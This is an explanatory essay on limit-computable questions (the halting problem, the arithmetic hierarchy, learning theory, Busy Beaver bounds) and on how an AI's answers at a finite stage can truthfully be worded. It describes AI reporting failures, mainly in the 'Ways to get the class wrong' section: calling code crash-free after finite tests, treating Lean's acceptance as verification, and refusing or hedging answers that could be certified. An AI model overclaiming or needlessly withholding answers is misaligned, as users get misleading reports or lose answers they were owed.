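# How an AI should report answers that are only reachable in the limit

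## Procedures that reach the right answer without signalling it

Suppose someone gives an AI model the source code of a program and asks, "Will this program ever stop?" This is the halting problem, which no program can answer correctly in every case. However, a simple procedure eventually settles on the right answer in every case. It runs the program one step at a time, outputs "no" after each step while the program is still running, and switches permanently to "yes" if the program stops. If the program runs forever, nothing in the procedure ever shows that the "no" is final. Such answers are *limit-computable*, meaning that some program's successive guesses reach the right answer and then never change, with no signal that this has happened. They create a reporting problem because an AI model has to reply at some finite stage.

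If the program stops at step 5,000, the procedure outputs "no" for 4,999 steps, wrongly each time, and "yes" from then on. If the program never stops, the procedure outputs "no" forever and is right from the start. Either way, it settles on the right answer after at most one *mind change*, the usual term for a switch from one answer to another. A "yes" comes with a *certificate*, meaning finite evidence that anyone can check, in this case by running the program for 5,000 steps and watching it stop. No amount of running certifies a "no". Halting therefore has a *one-sided answer*, meaning that finite evidence can confirm only one of the two possible answers.

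Now say that a million steps have gone by and the program is still running. Three different claims are within reach, and they are easy to run together:

- The current answer is "no".
- The procedure will eventually be right about this program.
- The current answer is right, so the program will never stop.

The procedure's current answer is "no", and the two cases just described prove that it will eventually be right. Even together, these facts don't establish that the program will never stop. Suppose one program counts to a trillion and stops, and another counts forever. After a million steps the procedure gives the same output for both, and the proof applies to both, but only one of them runs forever. A model that replies "it never stops, and my method is provably correct in the limit" is using a true statement about the method as evidence about the program. The mistake is easy to make because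 a guarantee of eventually being right sounds like support for the current answer.

### The definition and its history

The general definition replaces halting with any function f from inputs to answers. The function is limit-computable if there is a computable function g of two arguments, an input x and a stage s, such that for every x

f(x) = lim g(x, s) as s → ∞.

Because the answers are discrete (yes, no, a whole number), the limit is simpler here than in calculus. There is a stage t such that g(x, s) equals f(x) at every stage from t onwards. The stage t can be different for each x, and the definition requires only that it exist, not that anyone be able to find it. For halting, g(x, s) is 1 if program x stops within s steps and 0 otherwise. Each value of g is trivial to compute.

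The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician E. Mark Gold both introduced the idea in the early 1960s, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed their papers back to back in March 1965. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) relaxed the ordinary notion of a decision procedure by letting the procedure change its answer any finite number of times and by not requiring that we can tell when it has finished. He observed that if we always treat the latest answer as correct, we will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, although even then "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". In an earlier version, a 1961 report with the same title, he called this method "Humean induction", after the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past observations, however many, prove nothing about the next one.

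In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) counted a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm that produces an endless sequence of guesses gives the same correct guess every time after some finite point. An algorithm that switches between several correct answers forever does not qualify. Gold had already applied the standard to identifying a language from examples.

Putnam also showed that the limit-computable yes/no questions are exactly those that a program could decide if it had access to correct answers to the halting problem. Some questions are not limit-computable, and a procedure for them may need several nested limits.

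The same pattern occurs outside computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, last revised in June 2026) opens with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether they are all black. A bold method conjectures "all black" after the first black raven and gives that up only if a non-black raven appears. In either case, it reaches the right answer about the observed ravens and keeps it. A sceptical method never goes beyond what the evidence entails, so it never makes a mistake, but it answers only if a non-black raven appears. A black raven corresponds to a step after which the program is still running, and a non-black one to the program stopping.

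So the bold method is better by the standard of eventually being right. That standard is for choosing which conjecture to work with, and doesn't settle what one may assert to somebody else. An ornithologist who has seen 500 black ravens can reasonably adopt "all ravens are black" as a working conjecture, but should still tell a listener that all 500 seen so far were black.

The encyclopedia entry describes the bold method's lack of a signal with a phrase it credits to William James, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. James's own wording, in the lecture that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2* reprints, is that "no bell in us tolls to let us know for certain" when we have hold of the truth. He was writing about religious faith, and he thought that on scientific questions it was almost always wise to wait for the evidence. His distinction between absolutists and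 empiricists is still relevant here, because absolutists hold that we can know when we have reached the truth, while empiricists hold that we may reach it without infallibly knowing when.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks the likeness between ravens and programs is very close. Kelly (2003) argues in *Uncomputability* that uncomputable problems are analogous to empirical ones intuitively, mathematically and in method, and he recommends treating both as inquiries that converge to the truth without ever signalling that they have reached it. On his Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Kevin Kelly*, he points out that a program that has shown only a blinking cursor for an hour may still give an answer in the next second. The analogy holds for anyone who only watches the program run, but it weakens for someone who can also read the source code, because the code may contain a proof that the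 program never stops, and an ornithologist has no comparable source of proof.

### Why a guarantee of convergence gives no stopping rule

A procedure can be certain to settle even when no test can always detect that it has settled. For halting, this follows from a theorem of Alan Turing's. *Equivalence of Halting Problem to Convergence of Power Series* (2025) gives the theorem in its usual form, which is that the problem of determining whether a program P halts on an input x is undecidable, meaning that no program solves it for every P and x.

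The standard proof is short. Suppose a program H did solve it. Build a program D that takes the code of any program P, uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own code, and then does the opposite: D loops forever if H's output is "halts", and halts if H's output is "runs forever". Now run D on its own code. It halts exactly if H's output is that it does not. So H is wrong about D, and there is no such H. (A program with its input already filled in is just another program, so the question "Will this program ever stop?" is no easier.)

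The general result about limits takes even less. A *stopping rule* is a computable test for when to stop and treat the current answer as final. Let g be computable with limit f, and suppose some computable rule m named, for every x, a stage m(x) after which g(x, s) no longer changes. Then the value at that stage is already the limit:

f(x) = g(x, m(x)).

Suppose a computable rule m gave, for each x, a stage by which the computable procedure g has settled on its final answer, f(x). Then we could compute f(x) by computing m(x), running g up to that stage and reading off the answer. So if f is not computable, no such rule m exists.

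The argument works even if m(x) is only an upper bound on when the answer settles, so it rules out every computable upper bound, however large. For halting, m(x) would be a number of steps after which a program that was still running could be declared never to halt.

In practice, stopping rules tend to depend on the output and fire when it seems to have settled, for example when the answer has not changed for a million steps. The same proof covers them, since the first stage at which the rule fires can serve as m(x). So if f is uncomputable, every such rule has some inputs on which it either fires while the answer is still wrong or never fires. The million-step rule always fires eventually, but it is wrong about a program that counts to a trillion and then halts. A rule that fires only when the program has halted avoids wrong answers, but never fires on a program that runs forever.

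Every computable stopping rule for an uncomputable f fails on infinitely many inputs. If a rule failed on only finitely many, one could put the correct answers for those inputs in a finite table, use the rule for everything else, and so compute f. Waiting a billion steps instead of a million may change which inputs the rule fails on, but there will still be infinitely many.

This result applies to the class of inputs as a whole. A rule could still work on a narrower class, such as programs in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions. The result also does not show how often the million-step rule would be wrong on programs people actually write, and that rate could be low.

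### A class of questions and a single question

"Undecidable" is easy to misread because it has two senses, which Poonen (2012) separates at the start of *Undecidable problems*. It can describe a family of yes/no questions for which no single algorithm gives all the answers, or one statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. The halting problem is undecidable in the first sense. Whether one fixed program halts is a single yes/no question, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly. The answer is therefore computable, even if we don't know which of the two programs is correct.

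A proof can settle a single case for good, even when running the program never would. A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis is true exactly if a certain inequality about the divisors of a whole number n holds for every n. A program can test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. While the hypothesis was open, the only honest report on that program was "it has not stopped so far". On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found working with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next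 day. The answer "this program never stops" is now final because of reasoning about the program, not because the program ran for longer.

The undecidability of halting is therefore no reason for an AI model that receives the opening question to hold back on an easy case. If a loop has no exit, the model can prove that the code never stops, so it would be wrong to answer that nobody can know because the halting problem is undecidable.

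Searching for proofs while the program runs can give a final answer for some programs that never halt, but not for all of them. The method fixes a set of axioms that proves only true statements, lists every proof from it one after another, and runs the program alongside. If the program halts, or if a proof that it never halts appears in the list, the method reports that answer as final. Every final answer is correct. But if the method always gave one, it would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so there are programs that run forever but that the axioms cannot prove never halt. This links the two senses of "undecidable", since the lack of an algorithm for the whole family means that any such set of axioms leaves some individual statements unsettled. Stronger axioms may settle a given one of these statements, but others will remain unsettled.

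### Calculations that come with an error bound

Many ordinary calculations also approach their answer without ever reaching it, but most of them have *error control*, a computable bound on how far the current answer is from the true one. For example, the square root of 2 can be approximated by starting with the interval from 1 to 2 and repeatedly halving it, each time keeping the half that contains the root. After n rounds the interval has width 1/2ⁿ, so 34 rounds are enough to locate the root to within one part in ten billion. This gives a stopping rule, because the number of rounds needed for any chosen accuracy can be calculated in advance. A model that hedged such a result with "this is only correct in the limit" would be leaving out an error bound it could state.

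The two kinds of calculation differ in whether one can compute a bound on their rate of convergence, which has little to do with how slow they are. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner, 2007) illustrates this with sequences of fractions. If a computable sequence decreases steadily to 0, one can find out when it comes within a given distance of 0 by waiting until a term drops below that distance, however slowly the sequence decreases. Without the steady decrease this can fail, because some computable sequences converge to 0 with no computable bound on their rate of convergence.

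Even when the limit of a computable sequence is known, it can be impossible to compute in general how far along the sequence one must go to stay within a given distance of it. The halting problem gives an example. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let the nth term be 1/k, where k is the lowest-numbered program among the first n that halts at exactly step n, or 0 if there is none. Each program halts at most once, so only finitely many terms are as large as 1/k, and the sequence tends to 0. But if we could compute a bound on when the terms stay below 1/k for good, we could also compute how long to wait for program k to halt, which would solve the halting problem.

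Some calculations fall between these cases because nobody has yet found an error bound for them. Unlike the halting problem, they may still have a computable bound. Showing that they don't takes an argument like the one just given, and without one an AI should report that the bound is unknown.

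## Working out what kind of answer a question allows

An AI can report the square root of 2 to ten digits as settled, but it can't report "this program never stops" as settled just because the program has run for a million steps. What it can truthfully report depends on the kind of question, so it should classify the question first. Four steps are usually enough:

1. State the question with every "for all" and "there exists" spelled out, down to something a program can check.
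2. For each possible answer, ask what finite evidence would settle it.
3. Look for a computable bound, either on the error of the current answer or on how far a search has to go.
4. Write down which assumptions about the input the answer relies on.

For "Will this program ever stop?", the first step gives "there exists a number s such that the program stops within s steps". Any one s is easy to check by running the program for s steps. The second and third steps give that only "yes" has a certificate and that no computable bound on s works for every program. This analysis assumes that the input is the program's complete source code, so the program isn't, for instance, waiting for a message from a server.

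### Writing the question down

*The arithmetic hierarchy* (Hadzilacos, 2025) sets out the rules for classifying questions by their quantifiers, for computer science students. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type merge into one. "For every input and every number of steps" counts as a single "for all", because one search can run through all the pairs. A question becomes harder when "for all" and "there exists" alternate. Their order also matters, since it is true that for every whole number there exists a larger one, but false that there exists a whole number larger than every other.

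A correct formula can make a question look harder than it is. Hadzilacos gives two correct formulas for the question of whether two programs accept exactly the same inputs (a program accepts an input if it halts on it and answers "yes"). The formulas differ only in the order of some quantifiers, but one has the pattern "for all, there exist" and the other has the pattern "for all, there exist, for all". Anyone who found only the second would place the question a level too high. A formula gives only an upper limit on the difficulty, so it is worth looking for a simpler one.

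A quantifier adds no difficulty to a question if it is bounded, meaning that it ranges over only finitely many values. For example, "Is x even?" means "does there exist a y such that y + y = x?" The definition sets no limit on y, but y can't be larger than x, so the search is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses this example to make the same point. In practice, a time limit or a maximum input size often supplies the bound.

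### The classes

Let R be a check that a program can always complete. The classes for yes/no questions about an input x are then:

- Σ1, confirmable when true: the answer is "yes" exactly if there exists a y such that R(x, y). Any such y is a certificate for "yes".
- Π1, refutable when false: the answer is "yes" exactly if R(x, y) holds for all y. Any y for which it fails is a counterexample, and so a certificate for "no".
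- Δ1, computable: the question has both a Σ1 form and a Π1 form.
- Σ2 and Π2: the patterns are "there exists a y such that for all z" and "for all y there exists a z".
- Δ2, reachable in one limit: the question has both a Σ2 form and a Π2 form.

A question in Δ1 is computable because both of its answers have certificates. A program can alternate between searching for the two kinds of certificate, and it will eventually find one.

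It is less obvious that Δ2 consists of exactly the limit-computable questions. This follows from Joseph Shoenfield's 1959 limit lemma and an earlier theorem of Emil Post's. One of Hadzilacos's examples is the question of whether a program accepts exactly one input. The Σ2 form says that there is an accepted input such that no other input is ever accepted. The Π2 form says that any two accepted inputs are the same and that some input is accepted. The limit procedure runs the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and outputs "yes" as long as it has seen exactly one acceptance. Its output starts at "no", may switch to "yes", and may then switch back to "no" permanently. Two accepted inputs certify "no", but nothing the procedure can observe certifies "yes", or certifies "no" for a program that accepts nothing.

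The classes are nested, so every question in Σ1 or Π1 is also in Δ2. The useful classification is the lowest one. The usual way to show that a question can't go any lower is to prove that it is *complete* for its class, meaning that a program can translate every question in the class into it. Halting is complete for Σ1, so restating it with a different formula won't make it computable.

Many requests are for a quantity instead of a yes or no. *The Foundations of Spectral Computations via the Solvability Complexity Index Hierarchy* (Colbrook and Hansen, 2019) extends the classes to cover them. A quantity is in Δ1 if some algorithm computes it with error control, meaning that the nth output is always within 2⁻ⁿ of the true answer. It is in Δ2 if some algorithm's outputs converge to the true answer, whether or not anyone can bound the error. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli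 and Hansen, 2026) points out that these are the same classes as before for yes/no questions about whole numbers.

One-sided answers exist for quantities too. Colbrook and Hansen's simplest case is the spectrum of an infinite diagonal matrix, which consists of the numbers on the diagonal and any points where those numbers accumulate. An algorithm that has read the first n entries can output them, and all of them belong to the spectrum. But the next entry could be far from all of them, so the algorithm can't bound how far any missing points are from its output. The problem is therefore in Σ1 but not in Δ1. An AI should report that these points are in the spectrum and that there may be others.

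The example also shows why the fourth step is needed. If we know that all the entries from the hundredth onwards are equal, we can get the whole spectrum from a hundred readings, and the problem drops to Δ1. Colbrook and Hansen prove less obvious cases. For a broad class of infinite matrices, deciding whether there are any isolated eigenvalues of finite multiplicity takes three limits in general, but only two if we know how quickly the entries shrink with distance from the diagonal.

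### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

Formal learning theory, the field behind the raven example, has matching classes for questions about the world, with observations in place of computation steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hypothesis *verifiable* if, whenever it is correct, finitely many observations rule out every alternative, and *refutable* if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations rule it out. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, and the reverse is true of "all ravens are black". Verifiable hypotheses correspond to Σ1, refutable ones to Π1, and those that are both, such as "the first raven is black", to Δ1.

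A hypothesis is refutable only if, in every case where it is false, a finite number of observations would show that it is false, so one possible counterexample is not enough. Consider "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". A white first raven would refute this hypothesis. But if every raven is black, the hypothesis is false and no finite number of observations can show that. So the second step of the procedure has to cover every way an answer could be wrong.

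For some hypotheses that are neither verifiable nor refutable, a method can still be certain to settle on the right one. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Every finite sample, such as 100 white swans and 50 black ones, is compatible with both hypotheses, so an inquirer who waits for a contradiction before switching will never switch. The encyclopedia entry suggests switching whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. This rule settles on the right answer because the exceptions eventually run out, and the share of swans with the usual colour then grows towards 100%.

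Suppose exactly one hypothesis in a finite or countably infinite list is correct. It is a theorem that some method is certain to settle on the correct one if and only if each hypothesis in the list is equivalent to a finite or countably infinite series of refutable claims joined by "or". In the swan example, "all but finitely many are white" means "no swan is black, or at most 1 is, or at most 2 are", and so on. Each of these claims is refutable, since a third black swan, for example, refutes "at most 2".

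The first half of the proof assumes that every hypothesis breaks up into refutable claims. A method can then put all the claims for all the hypotheses into one list and always conjecture the hypothesis that goes with the first claim not yet refuted. Every false claim ahead of the first true one is refuted after finitely many observations, and from then on the conjecture is right and never changes. The second half assumes a method that is certain to settle on the correct hypothesis. A hypothesis H is then correct exactly if there is an n such that the method conjectures H at every stage from n onwards. For each n, the claim that it does so is refutable, because a different conjecture at any of those stages refutes it.

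The condition "there is an n such that at every later stage" has the pattern of Σ2. A yes/no question has only two hypotheses, and both must have this pattern, which puts the question in Δ2. The match is imperfect because Δ2 requires the method to be a program and the theorem doesn't.

The swan result also assumes that from some point on, every swan is the same colour. If both colours may keep turning up forever, there is a third hypothesis, "infinitely many of each", and no method can converge to the right hypothesis in all three cases. We can show any method white swans until it conjectures that all but finitely many are white. (If it never does, it fails when every further swan is white.) We then show it a black swan and repeat. The resulting sequence contains infinitely many of each colour, but the method keeps returning to the wrong conjecture. An AI that says "this method will eventually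 be right" should therefore also say what it is assuming.

### The strongest report for each class

For questions with no further proof available, the following table gives the most that an AI can truthfully report at a finite stage.

| Class | Strongest report at a finite stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1: computable, or computable to any chosen accuracy | The answer as final, or a value with its error bound | The root of an equation to six digits |
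| Σ1: confirmable when true | "Yes", with the certificate; failing that, "none found so far", with the extent of the search | Does this script halt on this input? |
| Π1: refutable when false | "No", with the counterexample; failing that, "no counterexample so far", with the extent of the search | Is this code free of crashes on every input? |
| Δ2: one limit, no error control | The current answer, labelled as current, plus the fact that it will change only finitely many times and any bound already certified | What is the shortest program that prints this file? |
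| Beyond Δ2: more than one limit | The finite facts found so far, with no promise that the current answer will settle | Does this code halt on every input? |

A proof about the case at hand, such as a proof that a particular loop never ends, overrides the table.

### Five requests

Suppose a user asks whether a script halts on a given input. If the script has halted, the AI can say so and give the number of steps. If it hasn't, the AI can say how long it ran and whether anyone has looked for a proof that it never halts. If the script has a built-in time limit that always ends it, the question is in Δ1, and the AI can answer "yes" without running it.

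*Is this code free of crashes on every input?* A yes means that for every input and every number of steps s, the code does not crash within s steps. The two "for alls" can be combined into one, so the question is in Π1. A single search can cover every input and every number of steps by running the first ten inputs for ten steps each, then the first twenty for twenty steps each, and so on. If there is a crash, the search will find it, and the input that caused it is a certificate that anyone can rerun. Unless and until it finds one, an honest report would be "no crash on the first 10,000 inputs, with up to a minute for each".

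Assumptions about the input can change what kind of answer a question allows. Suppose the code takes a single 32-bit integer and always finishes within a thousand steps. A computer can then check all of the roughly 4.3 billion cases one by one, so the question is in Δ1. Once all the cases have passed, "no crash so far" would be too weak a report.

*Does it halt on every input?* This question has the pattern "for every input there exists a number of steps", which is Π2. It differs from the question about crashes because a crash is a finite event and so can serve as a counterexample, while an input that is still running after an hour may finish in the next minute. Successful runs don't settle "yes" either, since there are always more inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on recursive functions lists halting on every input as complete for Π2, so no procedure with a single limit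 gets it right for all programs. The lack of certificates alone wouldn't show this, because the question about accepting exactly one input also lacks them and is still in Δ2. An AI can report "it halted on the first 1,000 inputs, and input 1,001 is still running after an hour". It may also be able to prove that the code halts, for example if every loop has a fixed number of repetitions and there are no recursive calls.

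*What is the shortest program that prints this file?* An AI can start with a program that contains the whole file and prints it. It can then run all the shorter programs side by side, switching whenever one shorter than its current answer prints the file and stops. There are only finitely many shorter programs, so it eventually settles on a shortest one. It usually can't tell when it has, since some of the shorter programs may still be running. This makes the request limit-computable (Δ2). Each program it finds does prove an upper limit on the shortest length, so the AI can report "the shortest program has at most 812 characters, and here is one" as final, even though its answer to which program is shortest may still change.

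*What is the root of this equation to six decimal places?* The equation x³ = x + 1 has one root between 1 and 2. Halving that interval 20 times locates the root to within a millionth, and to six decimal places it is 1.324718. The expression x³ − x − 1 is negative at 1.3247175 and positive at 1.3247185, so the root lies between those two numbers, and everything between them rounds to 1.324718. This check certifies the answer, so an AI can report it as final.

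*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) uses Alan Turing's notion of a computable number, which is a number for which some program, given any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. If an AI knows such a number only through these approximations, it can always give the value to within a millionth, but it may not be able to give the first six digits. Suppose the approximations get closer and closer to 0.5. The AI can report 0.5 with an error of at most a billionth, but it may never find out whether the number is slightly below 0.5, in which case the first digit after the decimal point is 4. If asked for digits, the AI can give the value and the error bound, and add that some digits are uncertain if the value is too close to a point where the digits change.

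### Ways to get the class wrong

An AI that places a question too low in the arithmetical hierarchy will report an answer as final when it isn't. Typically, it runs a million tests and then states that the code never crashes, which treats a Π1 question as if it were Δ1. It may also tell a user that the code fails to halt on some input because one run timed out, which treats a Π2 question as if it were Π1, with the timeout as the counterexample.

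Treating a question as harder to answer than it is can mislead as much as treating it as easier, though it looks more modest. If a user asks for a root to six digits and the AI replies that numerical methods only converge in the limit, the user misses out on an answer the AI could have certified. The AI makes the same mistake if it calls a question unknowable because it belongs to an undecidable family, when that particular question has a short proof.

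Calling a problem uncomputable without saying more also leaves out which answer, yes or no, finite evidence can confirm. For example, Thomas Hales led a computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. According to Colbrook and Hansen, the proof relied on deciding whether certain systems of linear inequalities with irrational coefficients have solutions, a problem that is not in Δ1. The proof is still rigorous because the problems it used are in Σ1, where an algorithm may fail to give an answer but never gives a wrong one.

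Sometimes an AI has a Σ1 formula for a question but doesn't know whether some bound makes the search finite, so it can't tell whether a better classification exists. This doesn't matter if it already has a certificate, which is valid whatever the question's class. Otherwise, it should report that it doesn't know whether such a bound exists.

An AI can also classify the wrong question. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that picks a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if such an n exists, even though the identity looks like school algebra. Whether n exists is a Σ2 question because it has the form "there exists an n such that for all x₁, …, xₖ the polynomial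 is not zero". Bastounis and colleagues prove that this question is complete for Σ2 when k is at least 9, so even correct answers to the halting problem wouldn't be enough to decide it for every polynomial.

A formal proof can easily skip the question of whether a number n exists. In the proof-checking language Lean, one can define n with a function that returns 0 if no suitable number exists. Lean then accepts the algebra even though nobody has checked whether n exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, no suitable n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. An AI that reported the textbook's claim as verified because Lean accepted the algebra would have answered an easier question than the one in the book.

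Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithfully translating mathematics into Lean is harder than the halting problem. This is true of a translator that must give a correct verdict on every polynomial in the family, but it doesn't apply to the passage with x₁ + x₂ − n, where one line of algebra shows that n doesn't exist.

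## Reporting bounds that can only improve

For some limit-computable questions, an AI can report more than its current answer. If a procedure only revises its answer upwards, every number it outputs is a permanent lower bound, and the AI can report that bound as final even though it can't tell whether the bound is the true value. The standard example is the Busy Beaver number, the most steps that any halting program of a given size takes.

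The programs are *Turing machines*, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. If the machine's table has no instruction for that combination, it halts. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s. (Some authors use BB(n) for the largest number of 1s left on the tape, so a report should state which one it means.)

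No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never halts. However, a program can approach BB(n) from below by running all the n-state machines side by side and outputting the longest run among those that have halted so far. There are finitely many n-state machines, so the output rises finitely many times and then stays at BB(n), with no signal that it has reached it.

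### Lower bounds and values

"BB(n) is at least B" is confirmable when true (Σ1), and a single n-state machine that halts after B or more steps certifies it. If someone later finds a machine that runs longer before halting, the bound rises, but the old one is still true. "BB(n) is at most B" is refutable when false (Π1), because it means no n-state machine halts after more than B steps. Claiming that BB(n) equals B requires both a machine that halts after exactly B steps and a proof that every other n-state machine either halts within B steps or never halts.

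In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a 5-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which proved that BB(5) is at least 47,176,870. Nobody found a longer run, and in 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured on that basis that the bound was the exact value. A proof in 2024 showed that he was right, but a long wait without improvement is weak evidence that a bound is exact. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a record of about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ steps for six states stood from January 1990 until July 2000, and the machine that broke it runs for more than 5 × 10⁴² steps.

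An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge supplied the second half in 2024, with a proof in Coq, a proof-checking language like Lean. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. There are about 16.7 trillion 5-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. Without these duplicates, the proof has to cover 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 never do.

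The machines that halt were the easier part. A first check of 130 steps identified all but 12,459 of them, and a second check of 4,100 steps identified all but 183. None of those 183 ran for longer than the 1989 machine.

The 130-step check also settled about 95% of the machines that never halt, by showing that they repeat one pattern forever, either in place or further along the tape each time. For most of the rest, the collaboration's programs searched for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and that contains no halting configuration. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever. None of the general methods worked on the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts repeating a pattern forever.

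The same observation can therefore be conclusive for one machine and not for another. If a 5-state machine is still running after 50 million steps, an AI can report as final that it will never halt, but a 6-state machine that has run that long may still halt.

The second half also needs a proof that other people can check. Allen Brady's 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107 relied partly on long printouts of the last unsolved machines, which he had examined to his own satisfaction. Blanchard and colleagues confirmed his value in Coq.

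For larger n, the second half can be out of reach. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. So determining BB(25) is at least as hard as settling that conjecture. They also cite a 748-state machine that halts if and only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(748), but it can still prove lower bounds, since any 748-state machine that halts provides one.

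### The record for six states

At the end of October 2026, the highest known lower bound for BB(6) was slightly more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The rightmost part of the bound, 10↑↑8, is a tower of eight tens. Its value is the number of tens in a second tower. The value of the second tower is the number of tens in a third, and BB(6) is greater than the value of the third.

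Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that one contributor proved a record lower bound in June 2025 and a higher one nine days later. The previous record, from 2022, was about 10↑↑15.

Nobody can check such a bound by running the machine. Harland (2026), in *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)*, thinks a person might just manage to check 47 million steps by hand, but not a run whose length has thousands of digits. Researchers instead prove shortcuts. For example, they might prove that whenever a machine enters the block 001 in state c, it leaves the block as 111 and comes out in state d. A rule for a block of fixed size saves only a constant factor, so for the longest runs they need rules with variables, which cover a block repeated any number of times. If all the rules are proved, the length of the run is reliable even though no computer has taken the steps.

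For the current record, Coq has checked that the machine halts and that its rules are correct, and researchers then estimated the number of steps by hand from those rules. Blanchard and colleagues give a lower bound of 2↑↑↑5, which is smaller than the wiki's for the same machine. The two can both be correct because they are lower bounds.

How an AI words a bound affects how long the report stays true:

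- "BB(6) is greater than 10↑↑15" has been known since 2022, and the later records don't affect it.
- "The highest known lower bound is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8" will become false when somebody breaks the record, so it needs a date.
- "BB(6) is about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8" has no support, because nothing limits how far the true value is above the record.

The last mistake also occurs in less obvious forms, such as calling the record "the best estimate" or writing that researchers are "closing in" on BB(6). Repeated improvements to the record don't show how far it still is from BB(6).

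### Upper bounds on the shortest program

For a quantity defined as a minimum, the AI can instead report an upper bound, which can only move down. For example, any program that prints a given file sets a permanent upper bound on the length of the shortest program that prints it. If an AI reports "at most 812 characters" and somebody then finds a program with 790, the report is still true, whereas "exactly 812 characters" would have been false all along. To establish an exact length, one would have to prove that every shorter program either prints something else or never stops.

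Compression software produces upper bounds of this kind, since a compressed file and the code that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original. A file that the software can't shrink much may still have a short program. For example, a few lines of code can print the first million digits of π, but a general-purpose compressor saves almost no space on them beyond what it saves because they are all digits.

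Counting gives a lower bound that holds for most files. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than 1 in 512 of these files have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the file. An AI can therefore say that a file chosen at random probably has no such program, but the count doesn't prove this for any particular file a user supplies.

Certifying a large lower bound for a particular file is harder still. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the axioms can't prove of any file that its shortest program has more than L bits. A program could search through all the proofs from the axioms until it found one showing that some file needs more than L bits, and then print that file. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number L, which takes very few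 bits to write down. So if L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits but prints a file that was proved to need more than L. Since the axioms prove only true statements, there can be no such proof.

### The machines that stand between the record and the value

Researchers call a machine a *holdout* if nobody knows whether it halts. To prove a value for BB(6), they would have to settle every 6-state holdout. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a count of 1,094 for August 2026. A count like this needs a date and a counting rule. For October 30, BusyBeaverWiki lists 608 holdouts if equivalent machines count once and 1,303 if they count separately, so these numbers can't simply be compared with the August figure.

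Researchers recognised 18 of the August holdouts as *Cryptids*. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines these as machines whose behaviour is completely described by a fairly simple mathematical rule, but whose halting depends on an unsolved and presumably hard problem. A single Cryptid is enough to block a proof of the exact value, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding a higher lower bound. Some known Cryptids probably halt and others probably don't. The wiki gives one of them a 2 in 5 chance of halting.

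Dos Santos and colleagues built a system that uses the language model Gemini to look for such rules. It simulates a machine for five million steps, picks out recurring patterns on the tape, has the model propose arithmetic rules for how the patterns change, and then tries to prove the rules in Lean. For eleven 6-state holdouts that nobody had analysed before, it found and proved rules that describe each machine's run exactly, so each machine halts if and only if its arithmetic system reaches a halting configuration.

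This settles what each machine does, but not whether any of them halts, so all eleven are still holdouts. The researchers call the rules "formally verified" without qualification, but write that the machines' halting behaviour "remains unresolved". They classify the machines as Cryptids only provisionally, "subject to community acceptance", because their definition is broader than the usual one, which also requires that people consider the arithmetic problem open and difficult. Their table lists the eleven in a separate column from the 18 recognised Cryptids instead of combining them into a total of 29.

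### Antihydra, step by step

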